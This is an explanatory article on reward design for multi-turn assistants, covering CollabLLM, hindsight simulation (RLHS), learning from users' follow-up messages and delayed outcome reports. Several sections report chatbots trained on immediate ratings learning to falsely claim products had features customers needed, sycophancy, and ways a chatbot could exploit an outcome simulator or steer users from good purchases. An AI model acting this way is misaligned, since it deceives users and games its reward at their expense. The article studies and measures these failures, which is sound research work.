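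Rewards that included simulated future turns gave better BLEU, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than immediate rewards. Longer windows generally helped, and the researchers chose two turns as a compromise between performance and computation. The most informative comparison is between the full formula with no window and with a window of one, because the two differ only in whether the score includes a simulated future. It supports the claim that simulating the future improves results beyond the effect of the interactivity bonus. However, the test covered one task, and both training and evaluation used simulated users.

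A coding example shows how the rewards differ. The user asks for a function that uses the Python library NLTK to tokenize a text file, which means splitting it into words and punctuation marks. The original model immediately writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes punctuation and common words, although the user requested none of this. The simulated user later corrects some of these changes, but the final program still fails. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors, and its final program passes every test.

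The helpfulness judge preferred the first reply, which looked more complete. The task score alone gave both replies zero, since the first contained a wrong program and the second only asked a question. Adding length and interactivity to the score put the question slightly ahead. Adding simulated turns raised the question's score much further, especially with windows of two or three, because those rollouts were long enough to include the user's answer and the corrected program.

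### The study with 201 crowdworkers

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole conversation at the end.

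According to the paper, CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model. The 17.6% is probably in percentage points, because 56.9% of users rated their document "very good" with CollabLLM and 39.3% did with the original model, a gap of 17.6 points. Average satisfaction may have risen by a different amount.

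The percentages are consistent with about 60 people per assistant, which would put the standard error of that gap at roughly 9 points. The evidence is stronger for engagement, where 63.8% of CollabLLM users found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% of the original model's users. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the other two assistants rose as the conversation went on.

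The comments help explain the ratings. One participant complained that the original model agreed with nearly everything and offered no discussion. Another said CollabLLM's questions made them think of things they had never considered. But a CollabLLM user reported having to repeat information, and a user of the prompted model said it kept asking the same questions.

The set-up favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before the chat, participants had to answer at least six planning questions about their topic, such as who the detective in their story was. Their instructions were then not to paste these notes all at once and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. Like the simulated user, they had answers ready and held some back. People who have only a vague idea of what they want, or who are in a hurry, might react differently.

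### Unnecessary questions

If a reward favours questions, the model may ask them even when the request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested this on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, in which the model should answer clear questions and ask for clarification of ambiguous ones. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and later goes home. "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The researchers used the version of CollabLLM trained on coding, so the test also measured whether the habit of asking carried over to a new kind of task.

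| Model | Asks about ambiguous questions | Answers clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on more than half of the ambiguous questions, over three times as many as the original model. It also did so on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so training did more than make the model ask more often regardless of the question.

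Training raised accuracy by about 37 points on ambiguous questions and lowered it by 18 on clear ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally, CollabLLM chooses correctly more often than the original model only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. The paper's main measure, the average of the two accuracies, gives each kind of question half the weight and so favours CollabLLM. On macro F1, which also penalises needless questions more heavily, CollabLLM scored 55.1, slightly above the original model's 53.3 and below GPT-4o's 56.6.

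Other ways of training an assistant to ask produce a similar trade-off. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) started from a prompted model that asked for clarification on 67% of ambiguous questions and 65% of clear ones in the AmbigQA test set. After training, the model was more selective and gave better answers to both kinds, but it still asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions, compared with 40% of ambiguous ones.

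Assistants more often ask too few questions than too many, though. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten off-the-shelf models and found that they tended to answer too early. Even a model trained to ask can ask too little. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models with patient or impatient simulated users, then compared requiring a fixed number of questions with letting the model decide when to stop. When free to stop, the model trained with patient users got answers to about 1.9 fewer questions per conversation, and the one trained with impatient users to about 4.8 fewer. Both left useful information uncollected. The simulated user's patience in training therefore affects how much an assistant asks later.

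Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one set of experiments from *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), models correctly asked for clarification on 72–80% of ambiguous questions but reached the right final answer on only 16–20% of them. That failure would show up in CollabLLM's task score, which includes the final result, but not in a score like the one for Abg-CoQA, which counts only whether the model asked.

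### Replications and successors

verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of an open-source library for reinforcement learning, makes the reward easier to reuse. It replaces PPO and DPO with GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier. By default, accuracy and interactivity each have a weight of 1. In the maths example, the penalty per token is 0.0001, a fifth of the paper's. CollabLLM's first author, Shirley Wu, co-wrote the recipe, so it is not an independent check on the results.

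An independent test had less encouraging results. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the original code to train Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer and smaller model, with offline DPO. Document BLEU rose from 32.2 to 33.1, less than the variation between runs of the untrained model. Maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%, and conversations became slightly shorter. The untrained model's accuracy was already far above the 11% in the CollabLLM paper, though the two set-ups differ in more than the model.

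The reproduction is a limited test of the reward because it left out both online variants. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also trained Gemma in live simulated conversations, but with a reward based only on the final task score. Maths accuracy rose to 89.3% with an ordinary prompted simulator and 91.5% with one they had trained for the purpose, but document BLEU fell to 26.1 with the ordinary simulator. Training on the model's own conversations seems to matter a lot for maths, but we cannot tell from these results whether CollabLLM's reward would have done better or worse than the final score in the same online training.

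Wang and colleagues, whose ITPO method divides the final score among turns, leave the same gap because they did not train a model with CollabLLM's reward for comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the document and maths tasks and dropped interactivity from the reward, keeping only the task score and a small length penalty. Copying the final score to every turn raised document BLEU from 25.0 to between 37 and 39, depending on the algorithm. ITPO's normalised version reached 45.2 at best. Large gains on this task are therefore possible without separate rollouts for every reply and without rewarding interactivity.

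Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, question the assumption that simulated users already know what they want. Someone who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" may not know which tone they want until they see some examples, so asking them to specify it doesn't help. The simulated user in *DiscoverLLM* has a tree of preferences, from general to specific, and can express only those it has already discovered. A reply earns a point for each preference it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for excessive length. It can earn points by showing a draft or by asking a specific question.

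The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way and included CollabLLM as a baseline. CollabLLM scored lower on their writing and drawing tasks, which they attributed to it often asking clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. The simulator's design partly explains this result, because CollabLLM had trained with users who knew exactly what they wanted. But 75 crowdworkers doing writing tasks were also more satisfied with DiscoverLLM than with the baselines, and finished sooner. The findings of both papers' human studies may hold for their own participants, since the people in the CollabLLM study had planned their documents in advance.

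Much stronger models have also been tested on CollabLLM's tasks, though without training on its reward. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports scores of 55.0 for gpt-5.4, 52.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 60.0 for Kimi-K2.6 on 40 problems when the models had the full conversation. The paper mainly studies changing how much of the earlier conversation a model receives. In one set of tests, this raised DeepSeek's coding score by 15 points in each of three runs. Some problems in long conversations can therefore be fixed without retraining the assistant. The experiments described here used the reward only on much smaller models, so its benefit for current leading assistants is unknown.

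### False statements during the conversation

None of CollabLLM's measures counts false statements made during the conversation. The code and maths scores give some protection against them by checking the final result. BLEU gives much less because it compares wording, and a draft can share most of its wording with the reference article and still contain a factual error.

The simulated user may not notice such errors. According to its instructions, a less knowledgeable user might overlook incorrect statements. This is realistic, but it means a false claim can go unchallenged throughout a rollout. The crowdworkers rated their documents and their experience, and Wu and colleagues did not report fact-checking what the assistant had told them.

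Clarifying questions mainly help an assistant find out what the user wants. The shopping chatbot from the first section could ask which resolution the customer needs, understand the answer, and still recommend a television that doesn't have it.

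## Letting the judge see the outcome before rating

That customer discovers the problem only when the television arrives, after they have already rated the chatbot. In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a model simulates what the customer buys and how the purchase turns out, and the judge rates the chatbot after seeing the result. A rating made after the judge sees a real or simulated outcome is a *hindsight rating*, whereas a *foresight rating* comes before the outcome and relies on the judge's prediction of it.

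### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, separate the conversation from the period afterwards in which the user acts. Only the later period counts towards the user's utility:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world $t$ steps after the conversation, $a_t$ is the user's action, and $\theta$ is the user's preferences, which the assistant doesn't know in advance. The reward $r$ measures how good each step is for the user. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $N$ sets how far ahead to look.

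Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what they now believe about the products. Write $EU(s,z)$ for the expected utility when the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The foresight and hindsight values both average this quantity over possible states:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

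The states come from $b$, the user's own beliefs, in the foresight value and from $P_W$, the distribution given by an *outcome simulator*, in the hindsight value. An outcome simulator is a model that generates what happens after the user acts. The paper calls this a world model.

The reply influences $z$, which appears twice in the foresight value, so a reply can raise that value by changing what the user does or what the user expects to come of it. The hindsight value keeps only the effect on actions.

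### The argument applied to one television

Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution, and the television on offer doesn't have it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and leaving the shop is worth 0. If the customer believes with probability $b$ that this television has 8K, their expected value from buying it is $2b - 1$, so they buy when $b$ is above 0.5.

| Reply | Belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value, simulator knows the product | Hindsight value, simulator gives 8K a 60% chance |
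|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic false claim | 0.9 | Buys | 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Hesitant false claim | 0.6 | Buys | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Honest answer | 0 | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A foresight rating depends on what the judge believes about the outcome, and the reply can change that belief. Training on such ratings therefore favours false claims over honest answers and emphatic replies over hesitant ones. Liang and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises it.

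The final premise is that drawing the outcome independently of the reply removes this gain. If the simulator has accurate information about the product, both false claims score −1 and the honest reply scores highest. Once the customer has decided to buy, a more convincing lie doesn't score any higher. To keep the simulator independent, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt, including the chatbot's claim about 8K.

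Liang and colleagues add that the outcomes can even come from the assistant's own model of the world. They argue that this model may contain errors, but the errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. In the last column of the table, a simulator that gives the television a 60% chance of having 8K is fully independent of the reply, yet the false claims still score 0.2 higher than the honest answer. Independence removes the reward for inflating expectations, but for the honest answer to score higher, the simulator must also correctly predict which purchases go badly.

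### From the conversation to the training signal

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises on products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping version, a program picks a type of product and creates three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has all the details, but the features are hidden from the customer, who has to ask about their one absolute requirement.

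Training proceeds as follows:

1. The customer, played by a language model, talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer reasons about what they have learned and buys one of the three options or nothing.
3. The outcome simulator produces the result, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. A judge who has the conversation and the result compares the chatbots of two shops and picks the more satisfactory service.
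5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices with DPO or PPO.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the judge and the outcome simulator, while the chatbots were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each setting had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. Ordinary training on immediate ratings uses the same pipeline without the third step. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix draws the actions after the conversation from the assistant's policy. This looks like a mistake, since the user takes these actions everywhere else.

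The paper distinguishes two amounts of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the judge learns roughly what a real customer would, such as whether the television they bought has 8K, but nothing about the televisions they didn't buy. With *oracle hindsight*, the judge receives all the information, including the features of the other options.

### How far ahead the simulation must run

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and everything after that point is missing from the score. Liang and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$. When one compares two assistants by the utility their users obtain over $N$ steps, the difference is off from the full difference by at most

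$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the most the missing steps could contribute. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 18 at $N = 0$, about 2.2 at $N = 20$ and about 0.09 at $N = 50$. Two assistants can differ by at most 20 in total, so the bound excludes almost nothing at $N = 0$, but the cut-off hardly matters at $N = 50$. The paper then extends the result to a judge who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. As $N$ grows, that judge's choices approach those of a judge who could see the whole future.

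The bound covers only the part of the future that the simulation leaves out. It assumes that the simulated steps follow the real dynamics, and running an inaccurate simulation for longer doesn't correct it. The paper also treats ordinary RLHF as the case $N = 0$, which misses the problem that hindsight is meant to solve. A judge giving a foresight rating predicts the missing future rather than scoring it as zero, and the bound has no term for how far a reply can inflate that prediction.

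The distance to the outcome matters little in the shopping task, because a single step shows whether the television has 8K. It would matter much more for advice about a degree or a course of treatment, where the result may take years to appear.

### What the reply can still change

Even when the judge sees the outcome before rating, the user's decision still depends on the reply, as it should, since advice that changes no decisions is useless. The reply's persuasiveness can affect whether the user acts on it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings therefore still benefits from being persuasive, but only when the resulting decision leads to an outcome the judge likes.

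The chatbot can still exploit the simulator. It can't raise the simulator's rating of a particular television, but it can talk the customer into buying one that the simulator already overrates. It can also lead the customer towards choices whose drawbacks are never revealed. The simplest case is wrongly telling the customer that none of the televisions will suit them. In Liang and colleagues' study with human participants, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot again, but people who had bought nothing received no new information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no way to find out.

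Hidden alternatives cause a similar problem for buyers. In one failure case from the paper, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them and cost \$950 and \$770 respectively, while the listing for option C doesn't specify. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells the customer that only option A qualifies, and the customer buys it. The racks adjust, so the purchase looks like a success, although the customer has paid \$180 more than necessary.

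For testing, the researchers calculate *true utility* from the facts: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The dishwasher scores $770/950 \approx 0.81$. A judge with oracle hindsight could notice the cheaper option, but outside a simulation few customers learn the full details of the products they didn't buy.

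The judge also still reads the reply. Using the prompt in the paper's appendix, it compares both shops' conversations and chooses the more satisfactory service. Under a separate prompt, it gives ratings from 1 to 5 based on whether the information was accurate and relevant and whether the interaction went smoothly. In both cases the judge is rating a service with knowledge of the result, which is different from calculating the expected utility in the definition. It can catch a lie about resolution when the 8K screen turns out to be missing, but a warm tone or a ready excuse could still soften its verdict. A developer could avoid this by training directly on true utility if the task has a formula for it, but most advice has none, which is why the method needs a judge.

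### Lucky advice and unlucky advice

Knowing the result can also make a judge less fair. A judge who sees only the result may rate good advice too low because it happened to turn out badly, or reckless advice too high because it happened to work. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether knowing the result changes how people rate a decision. They gave people everything the decision maker had known, plus the result. In one case, a doctor decides on a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Only 20 students took part in that experiment, but a preregistered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), supports the effect. Telling judges to ignore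 the result may not be enough. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven believed they should not take the result into account, yet those seven still showed the bias.

Another of the experiments used gambles, which leave no doubt about the odds. A man can take \$200 for certain or an 80% chance of \$300. The gamble is worth \$240 on average. Forty participants rated the quality of his thinking from −30 to 30:

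| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wins \$300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain \$200 | Would have won \$300 | 9.3 |
| Certain \$200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The odds are the same in every row, but the rating of the gamble changes by 14 points depending on the result. The rating of the safe choice also changes by almost 6 points depending on what the man would have won by gambling. This complicates the case for oracle hindsight. Revealing the alternatives helps when they are fixed facts, such as the price of another dishwasher, but when chance is involved, it gives the judge another irrelevant result to react to.

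Suppose an assistant advises someone to take this gamble, and the developer wants a score that doesn't depend on luck. The natural remedy is to simulate the outcome many times and average the results, which works if the score is simply the payout. The gamble looks worse than the safe \$200 in 20% of cases with a single simulated outcome, about 12% with an average of ten, and about 1% with an average of fifty.

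By contrast, averaging a judge's ratings favors the safe choice by a wide margin, however many outcomes the developer simulates. With the ratings in the table, the gamble averages $0.8 \times 7.5 + 0.2 \times (-6.5) = 4.7$ and the safe choice $0.8 \times 9.3 + 0.2 \times 15.1 \approx 10.5$. This ranking isn't necessarily an error, since participants may have had a sensible dislike of risk. But if the judge reacts too strongly to losses, averaging will preserve the overreaction, because it removes only the randomness in which outcome is drawn.

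Comparing single outcomes can make this worse. Suppose the gamble instead pays \$210 with a 60% chance, which is worth only \$126 on average. A judge who sees one simulated outcome and prefers the larger payout will choose the gamble over a certain \$200 in 60% of comparisons. DPO or a reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to favor the gamble, and more comparisons would not fix this. The ranking would reverse if the judge were nearly indifferent between \$210 and \$200 but firmly preferred \$200 to nothing. It is safer to show the judge the whole spread of simulated results before asking for one rating. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over states and approximate it by sampling repeatedly during training, so their definition does not reward luck. The problem arises when a judge turns each sampled result into a preference.

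It is sometimes fair to judge advice by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that a result can reveal what the decision maker knew, and that judging by results makes particular sense when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew. The shopping chatbot fits this description closely. It has the product details, so bad luck doesn't explain why it promises 8K on a television that lacks it. Luck could matter mainly for features listed as "not specified", where a chatbot that claims the feature is present may be right by chance. Medical and financial advice involves far more chance, so the shopping task can't show how serious outcome bias would be there. Baron and Hershey also studied people, and a language-model judge may react to results differently.

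### The user's next message as hindsight

A developer who doesn't trust a simulator can get hindsight from what real users do. The quickest source is the user's next message, since people often correct an assistant, complain or ask for a different version.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages without any judge. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often tell what was wrong with its reply once it has read the user's response. Write $x$ for the conversation, $y$ for the reply and $o$ for the user's next message. The researchers give the model $x$ and $o$ together and check how likely each token $y_i$ in the original reply now seems:

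$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before $y_i$. Training makes $y_i$ more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, a user receives a draft email and asks for a more formal version. Given that request, the model assigns much lower probability to "Hey", "Quick" and "Just", so training discourages those words when someone needs a work email. If the user instead asks what 27 × 4 is, the values of $A_i$ are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

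The researchers trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The conversations came from a curated subset, roughly 3% of WildChat, that is rich in complaints and corrections. Qwen3-8B improved modestly, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies with those of a reference model, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it scored 50.7 and 84.5, and its performance on difficult maths and coding prompts fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on those prompts.

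In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same collection in two other ways. One method rewrites unsatisfactory replies according to the user's follow-up. The other trains with a reward model that accounts for the user's long-term history. Both beat strong baselines on personalisation and instruction following.

The next message is real, but it comes too early to reveal many consequences. It can show that an email was too informal, but not that a television lacks 8K, because the misled customer hasn't bought it yet and may well reply with thanks. The message provides hindsight for later turns, but for later decisions it still reflects the user's expectations, which the reply has shaped. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the curated subset ended after one reply, so they gave the researchers no next message to learn from. In that data,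 a satisfied user looks the same as one who gave up.

Learning from the person who asked also raises the concern about sycophancy from the first section. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises the reward function of the user in the conversation. With simulated users who wanted a particular style, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time within 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the preference, the model soon adapted to the new one. It could presumably adapt as quickly to someone who wants agreement. The researchers warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading replies and that the method cannot by itself tell harmless signals from adversarial ones.

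### Reports from people who acted on the advice

The other way to get real hindsight is to wait and ask people what happened. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

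Among participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot was not instructed to give any. The 16-point gap is a better measure of the effect of advice-focused conversations than the 75.6% figure, though both are self-reported. Giving the chatbot access to participants' personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems reported following it, which supports the premise that replies change important decisions.

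After two to three weeks, the well-being of people who followed the advice was not noticeably different from that of the control group. A developer who used well-being as a reward would have found little difference between 20 minutes of advice and 20 minutes about hobbies, even though the advice had apparently changed what people did. Immediate reactions would also have misled the developer, because the advice temporarily lowered well-being.

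Timing affects what such a study can find. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app in a randomised trial with students and measured them repeatedly. Belonging and closeness to the university improved among students with the app but stayed relatively flat in the control group. Repeated measurements make a trend like this easier to detect, but each extra one makes the signal slower and more expensive to collect.

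Longer delays also mean fewer people respond. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction in case the people who returned differed from the rest. A reward based on follow-up reports would need a similar correction, since whether the assistant helped or harmed people might affect how likely they are to answer.

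None of these three studies trained a model on the reports, and doing so would be difficult. Each answer about the past three weeks covers a whole conversation, so the developer would have to divide the credit among the assistant's replies. By the time the answers arrive, the company may have replaced the assistant. Simulated outcomes avoid both problems, since a developer can generate thousands for a single reply in an afternoon. Delayed reports seem more useful for checking the simulator. If it predicts that most people will follow a piece of advice and benefit from it, a few hundred follow-up interviews can test both predictions.

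Even an honest report after the fact can be hard to score. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a ten-day trial in which people reflected on their careers, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or in a journal. Those who talked to the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans. They may have lost direction or abandoned plans that didn't suit them. The formula for utility takes the user's preferences $\theta$ as fixed, so it does not determine whether to score the result by the goals people had before the conversation or after it.

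## Measured effects on misleading and sycophantic answers

Customers in the RLHS experiments have simple, fixed goals. Each has one absolute requirement and, in some versions, also wants to pay as little as possible, so a program can calculate how well a purchase served them. RLHS greatly reduced the harm from false product claims, but its measured effect on sycophancy was small.

### Results with simulated customers

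Liang and colleagues used the shopping, restaurant and course settings described in the previous section. Each option has eight features, and each feature is present, absent or unspecified, so there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible descriptions of a single type of product. A user might insist on a particular feature, such as fresh pasta at a restaurant or a certificate from a course.

The researchers tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further cases per setting. True utility runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable product, with 0 for no purchase. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with the simulated customer's 1–5 rating rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

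| Algorithm | What the judge knew in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, outcomes from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Customers still rated the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5 on average.

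Partial hindsight raised utility by 0.89 with PPO and by 0.69 with DPO. SimPO, an offline method similar to DPO, reached 0.16 with partial hindsight. These averages don't measure how often the chatbot still misled people. A score of 0.18 could mean that half the customers found the cheapest suitable product while 32% bought an unsuitable one, or that most customers left without buying. The best possible average is below 1 because nobody can score above 0 when no product is suitable.

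With immediate ratings, PPO did significantly more damage than DPO. One plausible reason is that PPO generates new replies during training, which can produce more persuasive false claims than a fixed set of examples contains.

Satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41 under PPO when the judge had hindsight. Some of the drop comes from honesty, since a customer who hears that no television has 8K has less reason to be pleased. But the paper's table doesn't specify whether the ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot came before or after the outcome, so the timing may also explain part of the drop.

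In one test case, the customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Option A (\$1,807) and option B (\$1,475) could, but the listing for option C (\$953) didn't mention 3D. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could play them, and the customer bought C. The chatbot trained with hindsight explained what was missing from C's listing and recommended B.

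Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in shopping with both algorithms, and also in the restaurant and course settings. In those two settings, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility. The paper presents those results only as charts.

### False claims after training on immediate ratings

Utility measures the damage from bad advice but doesn't count the false claims behind it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted these claims for the Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings. The researchers made three versions of each of the 1,200 shopping cases, in which the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Another language model then classified the chatbot's claims in the resulting 3,600 cases.

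When the product lacked the feature, the chatbot claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the data didn't specify, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Correct claims about products that had the feature also rose, from 87.5% to 97.8%, so the chatbot had become much more likely to give the customer good news whatever the data contained.

The researchers also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions. Training had weakened the link between these probabilities and the model's claims to customers. They concluded that training had mostly changed what the model reported rather than what it represented as true. This is encouraging for hindsight training, because a model that still represents the facts can report them again once the reward changes.

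The rise was largest where the data didn't specify the feature. Hindsight is less reliable in those cases because an outcome simulator can check a false claim against a listing that rules it out, but has to guess when the listing doesn't mention the feature.

### The chatbot's own model as outcome simulator

In the last row of the table, Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes used to train itself and reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the ten-times-larger Llama-3.1-70B did the simulating. The paper labels the error margins for these scores, 0.041 and 0.025, as standard deviations, but with 1,200 test cases they are about the size one would expect of standard errors. If they are standard errors, the gap of 0.06 is only slightly larger than its own standard error of about 0.05, and the two simulators may be equally good for this purpose.

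This supports the claim that a simulator can contain errors and still remove most of the reward for false claims. But the test was easy because the outcome depended on a single feature of the product. It does not show that a small model could simulate the results of medical or career advice well enough.

### The study with 200 participants

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on people, both trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and drew ten shopping scenarios at random from the test set. They assigned each participant one scenario and one chatbot, with ten people for each combination.

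Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price, or make a decision. After rating the chatbot, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
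|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Users rated the two chatbots nearly equally right after talking to them, even though the hindsight-trained one led to higher true utility. Those ratings would therefore have given a developer no reason to prefer it. Immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility among users of the misleading chatbot, but they correlated significantly among users of the hindsight-trained one, as one would expect if its descriptions were mostly accurate.

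People also gave the immediate-ratings chatbot lower scores than the simulated customers did (3.74 versus about 4.9), although the two tests used different versions of Llama and different training algorithms.

Liang and colleagues generated the replies in advance, so participants with the same scenario and chatbot chose from the same prepared answers and did not provide independent tests of the chatbots. The reported p-value for utility, $4 \times 10^{-8}$, comes from a test that treats participants as independent. A more cautious analysis would treat the ten scenarios as the sample. If the hindsight-trained chatbot did better in all ten, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 1,000. That would still be good evidence for these products, but ten shopping scenarios cover little of what people ask assistants. Participants also could not converse freely with the chatbot,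 so a suspicious customer could not press it for details.

Participants made imaginary purchases, without spending their own money or receiving a product. Their "hindsight" was a message about whether the purchase met an assigned requirement. The median participant finished in just under five minutes. Real buyers might care more about a bad purchase, or might never notice the missing feature.

A separate study compared the simulated judge with people. For each of ten training scenarios, 30 participants dealt with two shops' chatbots and chose the better service. The judge's choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios give only an imprecise estimate of agreement with the majority, since a judge that agreed 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of matching the majority in all ten. The majority's choice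 also doesn't show how much the participants disagreed.

### Transfer to other tests

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping, then tested it on three public benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the version trained with hindsight was more accurate than the one trained on immediate ratings. The table gives results from the other two, HaluEval and TrustLLM. Higher scores are better, except for sycophancy.

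| Test | Original | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, hallucination (average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, refusal to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

Surprisingly, shopping conversations changed these scores. Among TrustLLM's hallucination tests, question answering improved most, with accuracy rising from 0.41 to 0.52. Multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 0.49 to 0.51.

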